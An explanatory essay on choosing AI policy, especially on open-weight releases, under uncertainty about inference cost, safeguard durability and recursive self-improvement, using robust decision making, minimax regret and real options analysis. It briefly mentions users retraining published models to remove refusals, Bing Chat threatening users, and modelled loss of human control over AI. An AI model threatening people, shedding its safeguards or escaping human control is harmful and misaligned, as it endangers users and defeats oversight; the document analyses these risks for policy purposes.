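# Choosing AI policies when key technical facts are unknown

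## What are the three unknown facts, and why must policy be chosen before they are settled?

AI policy under deep uncertainty means choosing rules and commitments for AI when the people concerned cannot agree on how likely the various outcomes are, or on how their actions would lead to them. Governments face this problem when they write laws for the most capable models, and companies face it when they decide what to build and release. Three unsettled technical facts strongly affect these choices: how much the most capable AI costs to run, whether safeguards can keep working once anyone can alter a model, and whether AI that does AI research will keep speeding up its own progress. Governments and companies can use robust decision making to find policies that give acceptable results across many possible futures, and real options analysis to estimate the value of keeping a choice open until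 more evidence arrives.

Suppose a company has trained a powerful model and wants to publish its weights, the numbers that make the model work, so that anyone can download, run and change it. A government has to allow or forbid this.

Governments face this choice now. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Some safety experts expect a ban before long. Hedlin opposes one, and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a state could carry one out. Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for both open source and "controllability", and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the Chinese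 government has yet to decide how to balance the two.

### How developers train, run, safeguard and release a model

A model is a large network of connections, and each weight sets the strength of one connection. In pre-training, developers feed the network huge amounts of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they do not. Training compute is the computation used in both stages. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

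Running a finished model, which is called inference, also takes computation. One copy may need only a few dozen chips, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), while a company with thousands of users needs thousands of chips to serve them. Developers have found that a model answers hard questions better if it first writes out a long series of intermediate steps. The inference compute needed for an answer therefore now depends on how many steps the model writes.

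Developers can add safeguards at several points. They can remove dangerous material, such as knowledge about biological threats, from the training data, and train the model to refuse certain requests. They can also filter out harmful questions and answers and monitor how customers use the model. Filtering and monitoring depend on the developer keeping the model on computers it controls.

A developer may keep a model for internal use, offer it through an app or a programming interface, or publish the weights, which makes it an open-weight model. Publication has large benefits. A hospital can adapt the model for medical notes without sending patient data to another company, speakers of a minority language can tune it to their needs, and outside researchers can search it for flaws. But the developer cannot withdraw the weights once they are published, and users can retrain the model on harmful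 examples until it stops refusing harmful requests. Since users can share the altered copy, one skilled person can remove the refusals for everyone else.

AI systems now help to build new ones by writing training code, helping to design experiments and chips, and generating training data. Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do further research. Heavy automation does not prove that this loop is speeding up, because laboratories may need more and more automation just to keep up their present pace, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

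### How each fact changes the answer

Suppose that the model awaiting release is good enough at programming to help with a serious cyberattack, and also to do useful AI research.

Inference is cheap if a small group can afford to run the most capable AI at full strength, and costly if only governments and large companies can. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that if a model needs vast amounts of inference compute to reach its best performance, the decision to publish its weights matters less. Anyone who downloads the weights must still pay most of the cost of using the model, so they are less useful to ordinary users and less dangerous in the hands of criminals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) covers the opposite case, in which cheaper inference lets more people run altered models and makes the weakness of safeguards more urgent.

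Safeguards are lasting if removing them takes about as many resources as building the dangerous capability from scratch, and removable if it takes far fewer. If they are lasting, an attacker gets little more from the release than the programming assistant the public gets. If they are removable, a government that permits the release is in effect permitting the release of the same model without safeguards, and should judge it accordingly.

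Self-improvement is compounding if each round of progress makes the next one faster, and bottlenecked if scarce compute, slow experiments or a shortage of ideas hold it back. If it is bottlenecked, the danger of releasing a model's weights is roughly the danger of the model itself, and defenders have time to repair their systems. If it is compounding, others may also use the weights to build something far stronger that no outsider has tested. But compounding is also a reason to allow release, since a ban would leave the fastest-growing capabilities with the few companies that already have them. Of the three facts, this one is the least clear guide to whether release should be allowed.

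Each of the three facts has two possible outcomes, so there are eight cases. The last column of the table is an inference from these definitions, and no published study supplies it.

| Inference | Safeguards | Self-improvement | What publishing the weights would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Lasting | Bottlenecked | Spread the benefits widely with little added misuse |
| Cheap | Lasting | Compounding | Limit misuse, but let many groups join the race to build stronger AI |
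| Cheap | Removable | Bottlenecked | Open misuse to almost anyone, with time for defenders to adapt |
| Cheap | Removable | Compounding | Open both misuse and further development to almost anyone, with little time to adapt |
| Costly | Lasting | Bottlenecked | Change little, for good or ill |
| Costly | Lasting | Compounding | Help rich organisations to speed up their own AI research |
| Costly | Removable | Bottlenecked | Give states and rich organisations a model without safeguards |
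| Costly | Removable | Compounding | Give them the same model, and a base for stronger ones |

A government sure of the top row should allow the release, and one sure of the fourth row has strong grounds to forbid it. If a government chooses a policy for one row and another turns out to be true, the outcome is worse than it could have been, and decision theorists call the difference regret. Many confident proposals depend on a particular row being true. Hedlin's case against a ban rests partly on the hope that American laboratories can develop lasting safeguards, which users cannot easily strip out. Hedlin's other main argument is that Chinese open-weight models will spread whatever Washington does, and it doesn't depend on safeguards lasting.

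The eight cases simplify a good deal, because each fact is a matter of degree. On self-improvement, for example, Sarma and colleagues distinguish a gradual acceleration over years, which would leave time to respond, from a rapid one over months or weeks, which might not. Both count as compounding here.

The facts also vary from task to task. Ord observes that extra inference compute helps most where someone can check the solution, as in mathematics and programming, so a model may be expensive to run at its best on a hard proof but cheap on everything else. The effectiveness of safeguards may also vary by task. A developer can leave material about pathogens out of the training data and still have a useful model, but writing malware takes the same skill as writing ordinary software.

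These facts also change over time. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that inference prices have fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At the slowest of those rates, a hypothetical job that costs $1,000 to run today would cost about $12 in two years. This matters especially for the release decision. A government might permit publication because few people can afford to run the model, but the price may then fall sharply while the weights stay public.

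Policy can itself change the facts, for instance by funding research into tamper-resistant safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on what builders and societies do, so the odds are not fixed. This is another reason no one can look up a probability for each row and choose accordingly.

### Why policy cannot wait for the answers

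Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects arrives slowly. If governments act early, they may introduce ineffective or harmful measures and may then be stuck with them. Waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious damage.

Acting too early and waiting too long both have costs. Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, warn that premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, raise barriers to open-source development, hamper the use of AI for defence, and discourage research, a loss that can't be measured. Waiting too long can leave dangerous capabilities in use without safeguards and lead to hurried regulation. They also argue that waiting can't be relied on to bring agreement, because experts with similar training who look at the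 same data still reach different conclusions, and may go on disagreeing until events decide the matter. For self-improvement, that could be very late, since the acceleration might happen inside a laboratory before outsiders see any sign of it.

Major laws take years to draft and put into force, and the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month. Developers keep publishing new weights while governments wait for the facts to be settled, so a government that has not decided about open-weight models is allowing them for the time being.

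Some politicians and researchers nonetheless want strong evidence before policymakers act. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Seventeen academics led by Rishi Bommasani took a more careful position the same year, arguing that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard if policymakers want highly committal measures.

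In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that a high bar of this kind is itself a policy choice with predictable effects. It favours risks that are easy to measure and have already happened. The space shuttle Challenger's record looked good until the launch that destroyed it, because its nine earlier missions had succeeded. A high bar also rewards companies for keeping quiet about failures. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong. The researchers add that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests delayed regulation for years by calling for more proof.

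The history is a fair warning, though it cannot show that any particular request for evidence is made in bad faith. The stronger part of the argument is a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems. Process regulation governs how they do it, by requiring them to register large models, commission outside risk assessments, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence, and they list 15 that governments could adopt without first agreeing on which risks are real. They answer the objection that this would burden developers by saying that the leading companies have already promised to do much of it.

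The two camps are closer on process rules than they sound, since requiring registration is not much of a commitment. The decision about releasing weights is harder to classify. A ban on publishing them is a substantive rule, so thin evidence counts against it. But publication can't be undone, so a government that allows it while the evidence is thin commits itself at least as much as one that imposes a ban, which could later be lifted.

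In a June essay, Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help to make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real threat. Amodei connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic and other safety advocates therefore backed measures that "preserve optionality" or give a better view of what is coming: transparency laws, export controls on chips, and data on AI's effects on work. Economists would say that such measures have option value. Anthropic supported transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois.

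Amodei now calls them "not enough". In the essay, he describes Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as the turning point because he thinks its skill at cyberattack showed that the risks had arrived. He calls for binding rules modelled on aviation, with compulsory testing and a power to block or reverse the release of models that fail. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of locking in its own dominance. The company does have a commercial interest in rules that burden its rivals more. By September Amodei's position had hardened again, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can catch up.

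The aviation approach fits closed AI models better than open-weight ones. A regulator can ground an aircraft or order a company to switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model's weights once they are published. Open-weight models therefore have to be tested before release, and if their safeguards can be removed, the tests have to be run without those safeguards.

### Unknowns in the background

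Other open questions matter as much as these three. One is how hard it will be to align AI systems, or make them behave as people intend. Bengio and colleagues explain that training objectives capture only part of what developers want, and that researchers often cannot trace why a model produced a given output. If alignment proves very hard, even a closed and well-guarded model could be dangerous, and compounding self-improvement would be much more dangerous than if alignment proves easy.

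Another unknown is how rivals will behave. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not, and countries face a similar pressure. Sarma and colleagues also ask whether current methods can reach human-level AI at all, and how fast the economy would adopt it.

The eight cases leave out all of these factors because adding just alignment and rivalry, with two outcomes each, would turn eight rows into 32, too many to reason about one by one. The omitted factors can still change the verdict on a policy. For example, an American ban on publishing weights may look sound in the fourth row of the table but achieve very little if a Chinese laboratory publishes a comparable model a few months later.

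## How can policies be compared without agreed probabilities?

To choose a policy under uncertainty, analysts usually estimate how likely each outcome is, multiply its value by its probability, and recommend the policy with the highest total, which economists call its expected value. Car insurers do this well because they have records of millions of accidents, but AI policymakers have no such records, and experts disagree about how the three facts will turn out. People then argue about the forecast instead of the policy, and opponents can defeat a sound proposal by casting doubt on the numbers behind it.

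Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed from the 1990s onwards, starts with the policies people are already arguing over rather than with probabilities. Analysts use a computer to test each policy in a very large number of possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. People who can't agree on the odds may still agree on what would make a policy fail, and sometimes on a policy that does well whoever is right.

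The idea grew out of a dispute at RAND over combat simulations. In April 1982 Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands, and a British task force set out on a two-month voyage to retake them. Everyone knew what ships and troops each side had, so sceptics challenged RAND's modellers to predict the war before the fleet arrived. The modellers declined, saying they had built their simulations for insight. The sceptics asked what insight was worth from a model nobody trusted to predict. Lempert and colleagues later replied that this was the wrong question, because a planner can run an imperfect model thousands of times, with different assumptions, to learn which fleet would cope with the most surprises.

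### How the method works

Analysts first work with the decision-makers to list four things: the policies to compare, the uncertainties outside the decision-makers' control, a model that links policies and uncertainties to results, and the measures of success. In an early study from 2000, Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should subsidise clean energy technology as well as taxing carbon. They compared a tax, a subsidy, both together and neither. Their model simulated producers who choose between energy technologies and learn from one another's experience. It had 30 uncertain inputs, such as how fast clean technology would get cheaper and how much damage warming would do. The main measure of success was the long-run value of world economic output.

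The next step is to run every policy through every future in a large set. Robalino and Lempert kept only combinations of inputs that let the model reproduce the previous fifty years of economic growth and energy use, and used a search program to pick as varied a set as possible. That left 1,611 futures, whose mid-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten.

Analysts then look for the conditions under which each policy fails. Statistical software can sort through thousands of results to find the few inputs that best separate failures from successes. In the climate study, doing nothing and using subsidies alone did consistently worse than a tax alone or a tax combined with subsidies. The tax alone did best where clean technology would spread easily by itself and warming would do little harm. Under other conditions, the combination did better.

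Adding the subsidy made results only slightly worse in conditions where the tax alone was better, but leaving it out made them much worse where the combination was better. Robalino and Lempert charted how likely someone would have to think each condition was for the tax alone to be the better choice. Readers can apply their own probabilities to the chart after the policies have been tested.

Finally, the analysts revise the policies and test them again, often after adding signposts, which are observable signs that the plan should change. As a last check, Robalino and Lempert used a program to search for futures that would overturn their conclusion. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

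For the decision about publishing an AI model's weights, the policies and uncertainties are easy enough to list, but building a model of how they affect outcomes is hard. Robalino and Lempert could check their model against fifty years of data, and nobody has fifty years of data on AI that does AI research. A model for this decision would have to rely far more on expert judgement.

### Three rules for choosing

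Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, formalize the choice between policies. Let w(c, s) be the value of policy c if the world turns out to be in state s. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Nearly all theorists agree that a decision-maker should drop dominated policies, but they disagree on how to choose among the rest.

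A decision-maker who uses expected value gives each state a probability and picks the policy with the highest weighted average of w(c, s). Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied, needs no probabilities. The decision-maker picks the policy whose lowest value of w(c, s) across the states is highest. Leonard Savage complained in 1951 that this was too pessimistic, and suggested using regret instead. The regret of policy c in state s is max w(d, s) − w(c, s), with the maximum taken over all available policies d. Under Savage's rule, minimax regret, the decision-maker picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

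Maximin and minimax regret give the same choice only in special cases, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains, although people often confuse them. Maximin depends on how bad a policy's outcome could be, while minimax regret depends on how much better the outcome could have been under another policy.

Suppose a government is unsure only whether self-improvement is compounding or bottlenecked. It can halt frontier development, allow open release, or adopt triggered controls, which take effect when a model scores above a set level on a test. The values in the next table are invented, and higher values are better.

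| Policy | Value if compounding | Value if bottlenecked | Worst value | Largest regret | Expected value at a 10% chance of compounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 60 | −20 | −20 | 100 | −12 |
| Triggered controls | −30 | 50 | −30 | 90 | 42 |
| Open release | −100 | 80 | −100 | 160 | 62 |

If self-improvement is compounding, the halt gives the best result, 60. Triggered controls then have a regret of 60 − (−30) = 90, and open release has a regret of 160. If self-improvement is bottlenecked, open release gives the best result, 80, so the halt has a regret of 100 and triggered controls have a regret of 30.

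Each rule leads to a different policy. A government that follows maximin halts, because the worst value for halting, −20, is better than the worst value for either other policy. If it follows minimax regret, it adopts triggered controls, which are not the best option in either case but are never more than 90 below the best. If it assigns a 10% chance to compounding and maximizes expected value, it allows open release.

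The government could also ask how likely compounding would have to be to change its choice of policy. With these payoffs, open release has the highest expected value if the chance of compounding is below 30%, triggered controls if it is between 30% and about 44%, and the halt if it is higher. Two ministers who put the chance at 32% and 42% can therefore agree on triggered controls without settling on a probability. If their estimates were 10% and 60%, they would favor different policies, but they would know that they disagreed because of their estimates of this probability.

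### A study of carbon emissions

In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built a table of the same kind with 100 policies and 100 possible worlds. Economists have many models of how climate and the economy affect each other, but they don't agree on how to tell which is right. The researchers created the 100 worlds by combining five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two dates when the world could start removing more carbon dioxide than it emits, and five estimates of the damage from warming. They computed the best path of emissions cuts for each world, which gave them the 100 policies, and then tested every policy in every world.

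The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches full decarbonisation in 2050, sooner than about 80% of the paths. Peak warming on this path averages 2.2°C across the 100 worlds and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all combinations of paths and worlds, peak warming goes as high as 5°C.

Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon produced, on average, roughly four times as much regret as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as high. The largest losses occurred in scenarios where warming does lasting damage to economic growth. When one mistake does far more harm than its opposite, a government that wants to limit regret errs on the side of the less harmful one. The same would hold for AI if publishing model weights too early did far more harm than publishing them too late, or the other way round.

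Rennels and colleagues also gave all 100 worlds equal probability and computed the path with the highest expected value. That path reaches full decarbonisation nearly thirty years later than the one chosen to avoid regret. They conclude that averaging over models may lead to weaker emissions cuts than avoiding regret would.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. The researchers also picked the path with the lowest average regret, and it too reaches full decarbonisation in 2050. With equal weights, choosing the lowest average regret is the same as choosing the highest average value, because the best achievable value in each world does not depend on which policy the government picks. This path and the equal-probability path should therefore not be thirty years apart. The likely reason they are is that the regret paths had to come from the list of 100, each tailored to a single world, while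 the equal-probability path could take any shape. Some of the robust path's speed may therefore come from the list of candidates.

The policies in the study also never change in response to new evidence. Rennels and colleagues leave such changes to future research, but they could matter more for AI than anything else in the analysis, because evidence about AI arrives month by month.

### Objections to robustness

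When policies are compared by their largest regret, adding a policy that nobody wants can change which one wins. Suppose the invented payoffs also included a worldwide programme to destroy AI chips, worth 80 if self-improvement is compounding and −300 if it is bottlenecked. The best result under compounding would rise from 60 to 80, so the largest regret of triggered controls would rise from 90 to 110. The largest regret of the halt would still be 100, so the halt would now win. The chip programme itself would have a largest regret of 380, and only someone more than 93% sure of compounding would choose it on expected value, but a lobbyist who wanted a halt could propose it to make the halt win.

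Maximin and expected value do not have this problem, because neither compares a policy with its rivals in the same state. An analyst can also avoid it by testing each policy against a fixed threshold, such as never scoring below −50. The halt and triggered controls pass that test, while open release and the chip programme fail. Including the chip programme does not change the results for the other policies.

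An absolute standard suits the eight cases for this reason. A policy holds up if, in every case, it either gives an acceptable result or leaves time to change course. It fails badly if, in at least one case, it causes or does not prevent a large loss and there is no chance left to change course. The drawbacks are that someone has to decide what is acceptable and that several policies, or none, may meet the standard.

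The comparison also depends on which futures are listed. Dominitz and Manski point out that a decision-maker who lists too few will wrongly discard some policies as dominated, while one who lists too many will keep policies that credible evidence has already ruled out. In the carbon study, most of the largest regrets come from the one damage estimate in which warming does lasting harm to growth, and removing that estimate would probably slow the recommended cuts. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, argues that governments deciding whether to use machine learning in public decisions may not have identified all the options and consequences, or even where the decision begins and ends.

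Forecasters can also overlook possible futures. They assign probabilities to a list of futures, and when they notice a new one, they must take probability away from the others. Robust decision making at least assigns someone to look for missing futures. But a search program can only combine the inputs people give it, so it will not find a future that nobody thought to model.

A more serious complaint is that ignoring probabilities gives far-fetched cases too much weight. With the original three policies, a government that follows minimax regret would choose triggered controls over open release even if the chance of compounding were one in a million, and would almost certainly lose 30 points as a result. It might also neglect harms that are much more likely than the worst case. Dropping the least plausible futures helps, but deciding which ones to drop requires a judgement about probability.

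Experts who can't agree on a single probability may still agree on a range, and analysts can use that range to answer much of this complaint. Suppose they agree that the chance of compounding is between 10% and 40%. Open release then falls short of the best policy's expected value by at most 10 points, which happens when the chance is 40%. Triggered controls fall short by up to 20 points, when the chance is 10%. Minimax regret over that range therefore leads to open release, although it led to triggered controls when the probability had no limits. Another remedy, common in robust decision making, is to count the futures in which a policy's regret stays below a set limit, so that one extreme future can't determine the choice. But counting treats every future as equally important, which is also a judgement.

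The payoffs also contain hidden value judgements. The −20 for a halt when self-improvement is bottlenecked covers delayed medicines, lost income and much else. If someone thought this too harsh and used −5 instead, the largest regret of the halt would fall from 100 to 85, and the halt would beat triggered controls. Dominitz and Manski note that decision theory does not specify what people should value.

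Expected value depends on the same payoffs, so going back to forecasting would not avoid this problem. Analysts can report lives, income and concentration of power separately, and check whether the ranking of policies changes when the weights do. Rennels and colleagues tried a higher discount rate, which gives less weight to people in the distant future. This generally slowed the cuts, but the robust path was still strict.

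### What has been tried for AI

Proposals to use these methods for AI go back at least to 2022. *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, an article based on a conference talk that year, introduced the methods to policy researchers, and its sequel, *Rebooting AI Governance*, sketched how they would work. An analyst would simulate governments, companies and users, each following their own rules, and then search tens of thousands of scenarios for policies that do well on several measures. The sequel outlines two examples, fairness between demographic groups and existential risk, but it describes both as rough and preliminary and contains no results. In 2026, advocates of the method were still calling for someone to build such a model.

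Written scenarios are more common. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) contains five, including one in which capabilities plateau. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also contains five, intended to help officials test their assumptions and write policies that can work in different futures. Both sets are qualitative, so officials have to judge how a policy would fare in each scenario.

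The AI Futures Project, known for its forecast *AI 2027*, proposes a tougher exercise in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025). It asks anyone with a policy proposal to write a plausible, detailed story in which the proposal makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next, and whether every company and government in the story is doing what best serves its own interests.

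Many proposals run into trouble at this point. Someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of advanced AI may be unable to describe what it would involve. People who want to beat China to advanced AI may have no plan for the year or so before China catches up.

The exercise also changed the group's own plans. In its next story, the group wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause, but realised that neither could reliably check the other's compliance because much of the technology for doing so did not exist yet. The group therefore added a crash programme to develop it.

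A single story can test a policy only in the conditions the story describes. In *AI 2027*, an American company uses AI to speed up its research 50-fold while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The group argues that making developers legally liable for harm would do little in that situation, because the company must risk losing either control of its AI or its lead over the rival. The group accepts that liability may look better to someone mainly worried about deliberate misuse. Among the eight cases, the story tests liability where self-improvement compounds but not where it is bottlenecked.

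The AI Futures Project recognises that people tend to overrate the likelihood of a story they have imagined in detail, and that a policy may work in one story and still be bad. The group therefore recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds, and is writing several scenarios with different starting points. Scenario scrutiny is most useful for exposing a vague or self-defeating plan before anyone puts effort into modelling it.

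The closest thing to a quantitative study for AI is Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (late 2026). It models an AI company that gives 50% of its computing power to research on stronger models, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. At full speed, the company goes from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. In the model, a regulator can move computing power into safety research, within limits on how much service customers lose and how late each advance arrives. Raising the safety share to about 15% by taking computing power from customers cuts the chance of catastrophe to 58%. Doing most of the extra safety work early, with the same total loss of service to customers, cuts it to 51%.

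Gan then asks what the regulator should do before anyone knows how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possible safety technologies and uses minimax regret to choose one fixed division of computing power for all of them. Gan finds that the regulator loses little by committing in advance, unless safety work also makes the models more capable.

The 75% is an assumption built from people's judgements of the risk, so none of these percentages is a forecast. Gan also has to assume how quickly the benefit to customers of extra computing power tails off, and describes this assumption as a choice about how to value services, not an estimate. Under the main assumption, the computing power for all the extra safety work should come from customer services, provided customers can use the computing power that research frees when it finishes. If their benefit tails off faster, the company should also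 cut its research on stronger models, from 50% to 38%.

Of the three facts behind the eight cases, Gan's model varies only self-improvement, not the cost of running AI or the durability of safeguards. The main version assumes that, given the same computing power, the AI at the end of the 18 months does research ten times as fast as the AI at the start. Gan also tries 3 and 30 times, and the result is the same. Customers should give up computing power if they can use all of the computing power that is freed, and research should give it up if customers can use none of it. The policies in the model are ways of dividing one company's computers. No published study appears to test laws on release, or a halt, against all three facts together.

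A government cannot keep some promises in every possible future, however well it chooses. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines two that people have proposed making together: a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe, for example 1%, and a deadline under which no advance may arrive more than 12 months late. To stay under a tight ceiling, developers need a minimum amount of safety knowledge before the deadline. Unless they know that safety research will produce that much in time, nobody can guarantee both. A government must then either let the delay grow to keep the ceiling or let the risk vary to keep the deadline.

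## When is it better to wait, and when does waiting close off choices?

A government that is unsure whether to allow a model's release can put off the decision until it knows more. Real options analysis estimates what the freedom to wait is worth. The name comes from finance, where an option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share later at a price fixed today. Similarly, the owner of an empty building plot can build now, later or never.

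### Land and factories

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of waiting in 1974 for decisions about land, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) describes an authority that can preserve or develop a tract of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent. The authority doesn't know at first what the future benefits will be worth, but it will know by the start of the second period.

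Cost-benefit analysts used to replace unknown benefits with their average and choose the land use with the greatest net benefit, and Fisher admits to having done the same. This undervalues preservation because an authority can still develop preserved land after learning more about the benefits, but it can't undo development. This is true even if the authority is indifferent to risk.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the business version of the argument for waiting famous in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Pindyck (1990) had already illustrated it in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At 10% interest the factory is worth $1,100, so building it now brings a gain of $300.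 Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. The usual test, whether the investment is worth more than it costs, would lead the company to build now and gain $86 less than it would by waiting. If the factory cost less than $642, the company should build at once, because the lost year of sales would outweigh the chance to avoid a bad investment.

Waiting has value when the act can't be undone, the decision-maker will learn something useful in the meantime, and the choice will still be there afterwards. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* stresses that delay gains nothing if nobody can reduce the uncertainty. Pindyck gives examples where the choice disappears, such as when a mining lease is about to expire or a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm.

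Even when all three conditions hold, the value of waiting may be modest. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which this value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests are worth to the rest of the world.

### Releasing a model this year or next

Suppose publishing a model's weights brings benefits of 10 a year for two years. There is a 15% chance that the model's safeguards turn out to be removable, in which case the release causes a loss of 100. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity a benefit next year counts as much as one today. Releasing now has an expected value of 2 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = 5.

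Now suppose the developer can spend the first year on tests that settle whether the safeguards can be removed. If the safeguards hold, which has a probability of 0.85, the developer releases the model and the public gets one year of benefits. If they don't, the developer keeps the weights private. Waiting is therefore worth 0.85 × 10 = 8.5, and the option value is 8.5 − 5 = 3.5.

Economists use "option value" for two different quantities. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains that Dixit and Pindyck measure how much someone gains from being able to wait rather than having to choose now or never, which is 3.5 in this example. Arrow and Fisher measure the value of learning to someone who is going to wait anyway. That is 8.5 here, because a developer who waited and learned nothing would end up with 0. Both measures lead to the same decision if analysts use them correctly, but reporting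 8.5 as the gain from waiting would overstate it.

The 0 comes from the second condition. If the tests teach the developer nothing, a release next year would bring 10 in benefits and an expected loss of 15, so the developer would never release the model and would get 0, which is worse than the 5 from releasing now. If the tests never raise a false alarm but sometimes miss removable safeguards, they have to catch about 74% of such cases before waiting is better than releasing now.

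The third condition can fail because of a rival. Let q be the probability that a rival releases an equivalent model during the year and causes the same loss if the safeguards are removable. The expected loss from the rival's release is 0.15 × 100 × q, or 15q, so waiting is worth 8.5 − 15q. Waiting is worse than releasing now if q is above about 0.23.

This calculation includes the harm from the rival's model but none of its benefits. That may suit a company, or a government that cares only about its own industry. If the rival released at the start of the year and the public benefited just as much from its model, waiting would be worth 8.5 − 3.5q, which never falls below 5. The case for hurrying in this example therefore depends on whether we count the benefits of the rival's model.

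People who disagree about the 15% can still agree to wait. As long as a rival is unlikely to move first, waiting for a conclusive test is better than releasing immediately whenever the chance that the safeguards can be removed is above about 11%.

### How quickly should an economy adopt AI?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. For example, they suggest that schools may be unable to give up language models even if it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

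Society learns about the risk just by watching whether a disaster occurs. Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so. While nothing goes wrong, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). A sector should switch to AI once its immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss, which is μ × λ × the chance of being unable to switch back × the loss from being stuck. The least dangerous sectors should therefore switch first, and the rest should follow as μ falls.

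In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume an initial 20% chance of disaster, arriving after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors that had switched to the new technology would then be unable to switch back, and the damage would be one to five times their output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

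In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly if the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. They assume that damage grows with the technology's power, so faster improvement makes a disaster worse. Faster improvement also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. Where the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

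The long timetable depends heavily on how slowly people learn. With the paper's numbers, 20 years without a disaster lower the 20% probability only to about 8%. If a disaster took two years on average to arrive instead of 20, with all else unchanged, the same formula would give full adoption after about 12 or 13 years. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the new technology improves more slowly than the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4% a year in the example. That rules out the explosive growth some people expect from compounding self-improvement.

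Their argument for regulation depends less on these numbers. Companies bear only part of the damage they cause, so they adopt the technology too early. A tax tailored to each sector could correct this, but a government would need to know the possible damage in detail to set it. A simpler measure is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

### When harm shows up only in use

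Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much this assumption matters. In Gans's two-period model, wider use of AI in the first period makes the regulator more likely to discover any harm before the second.

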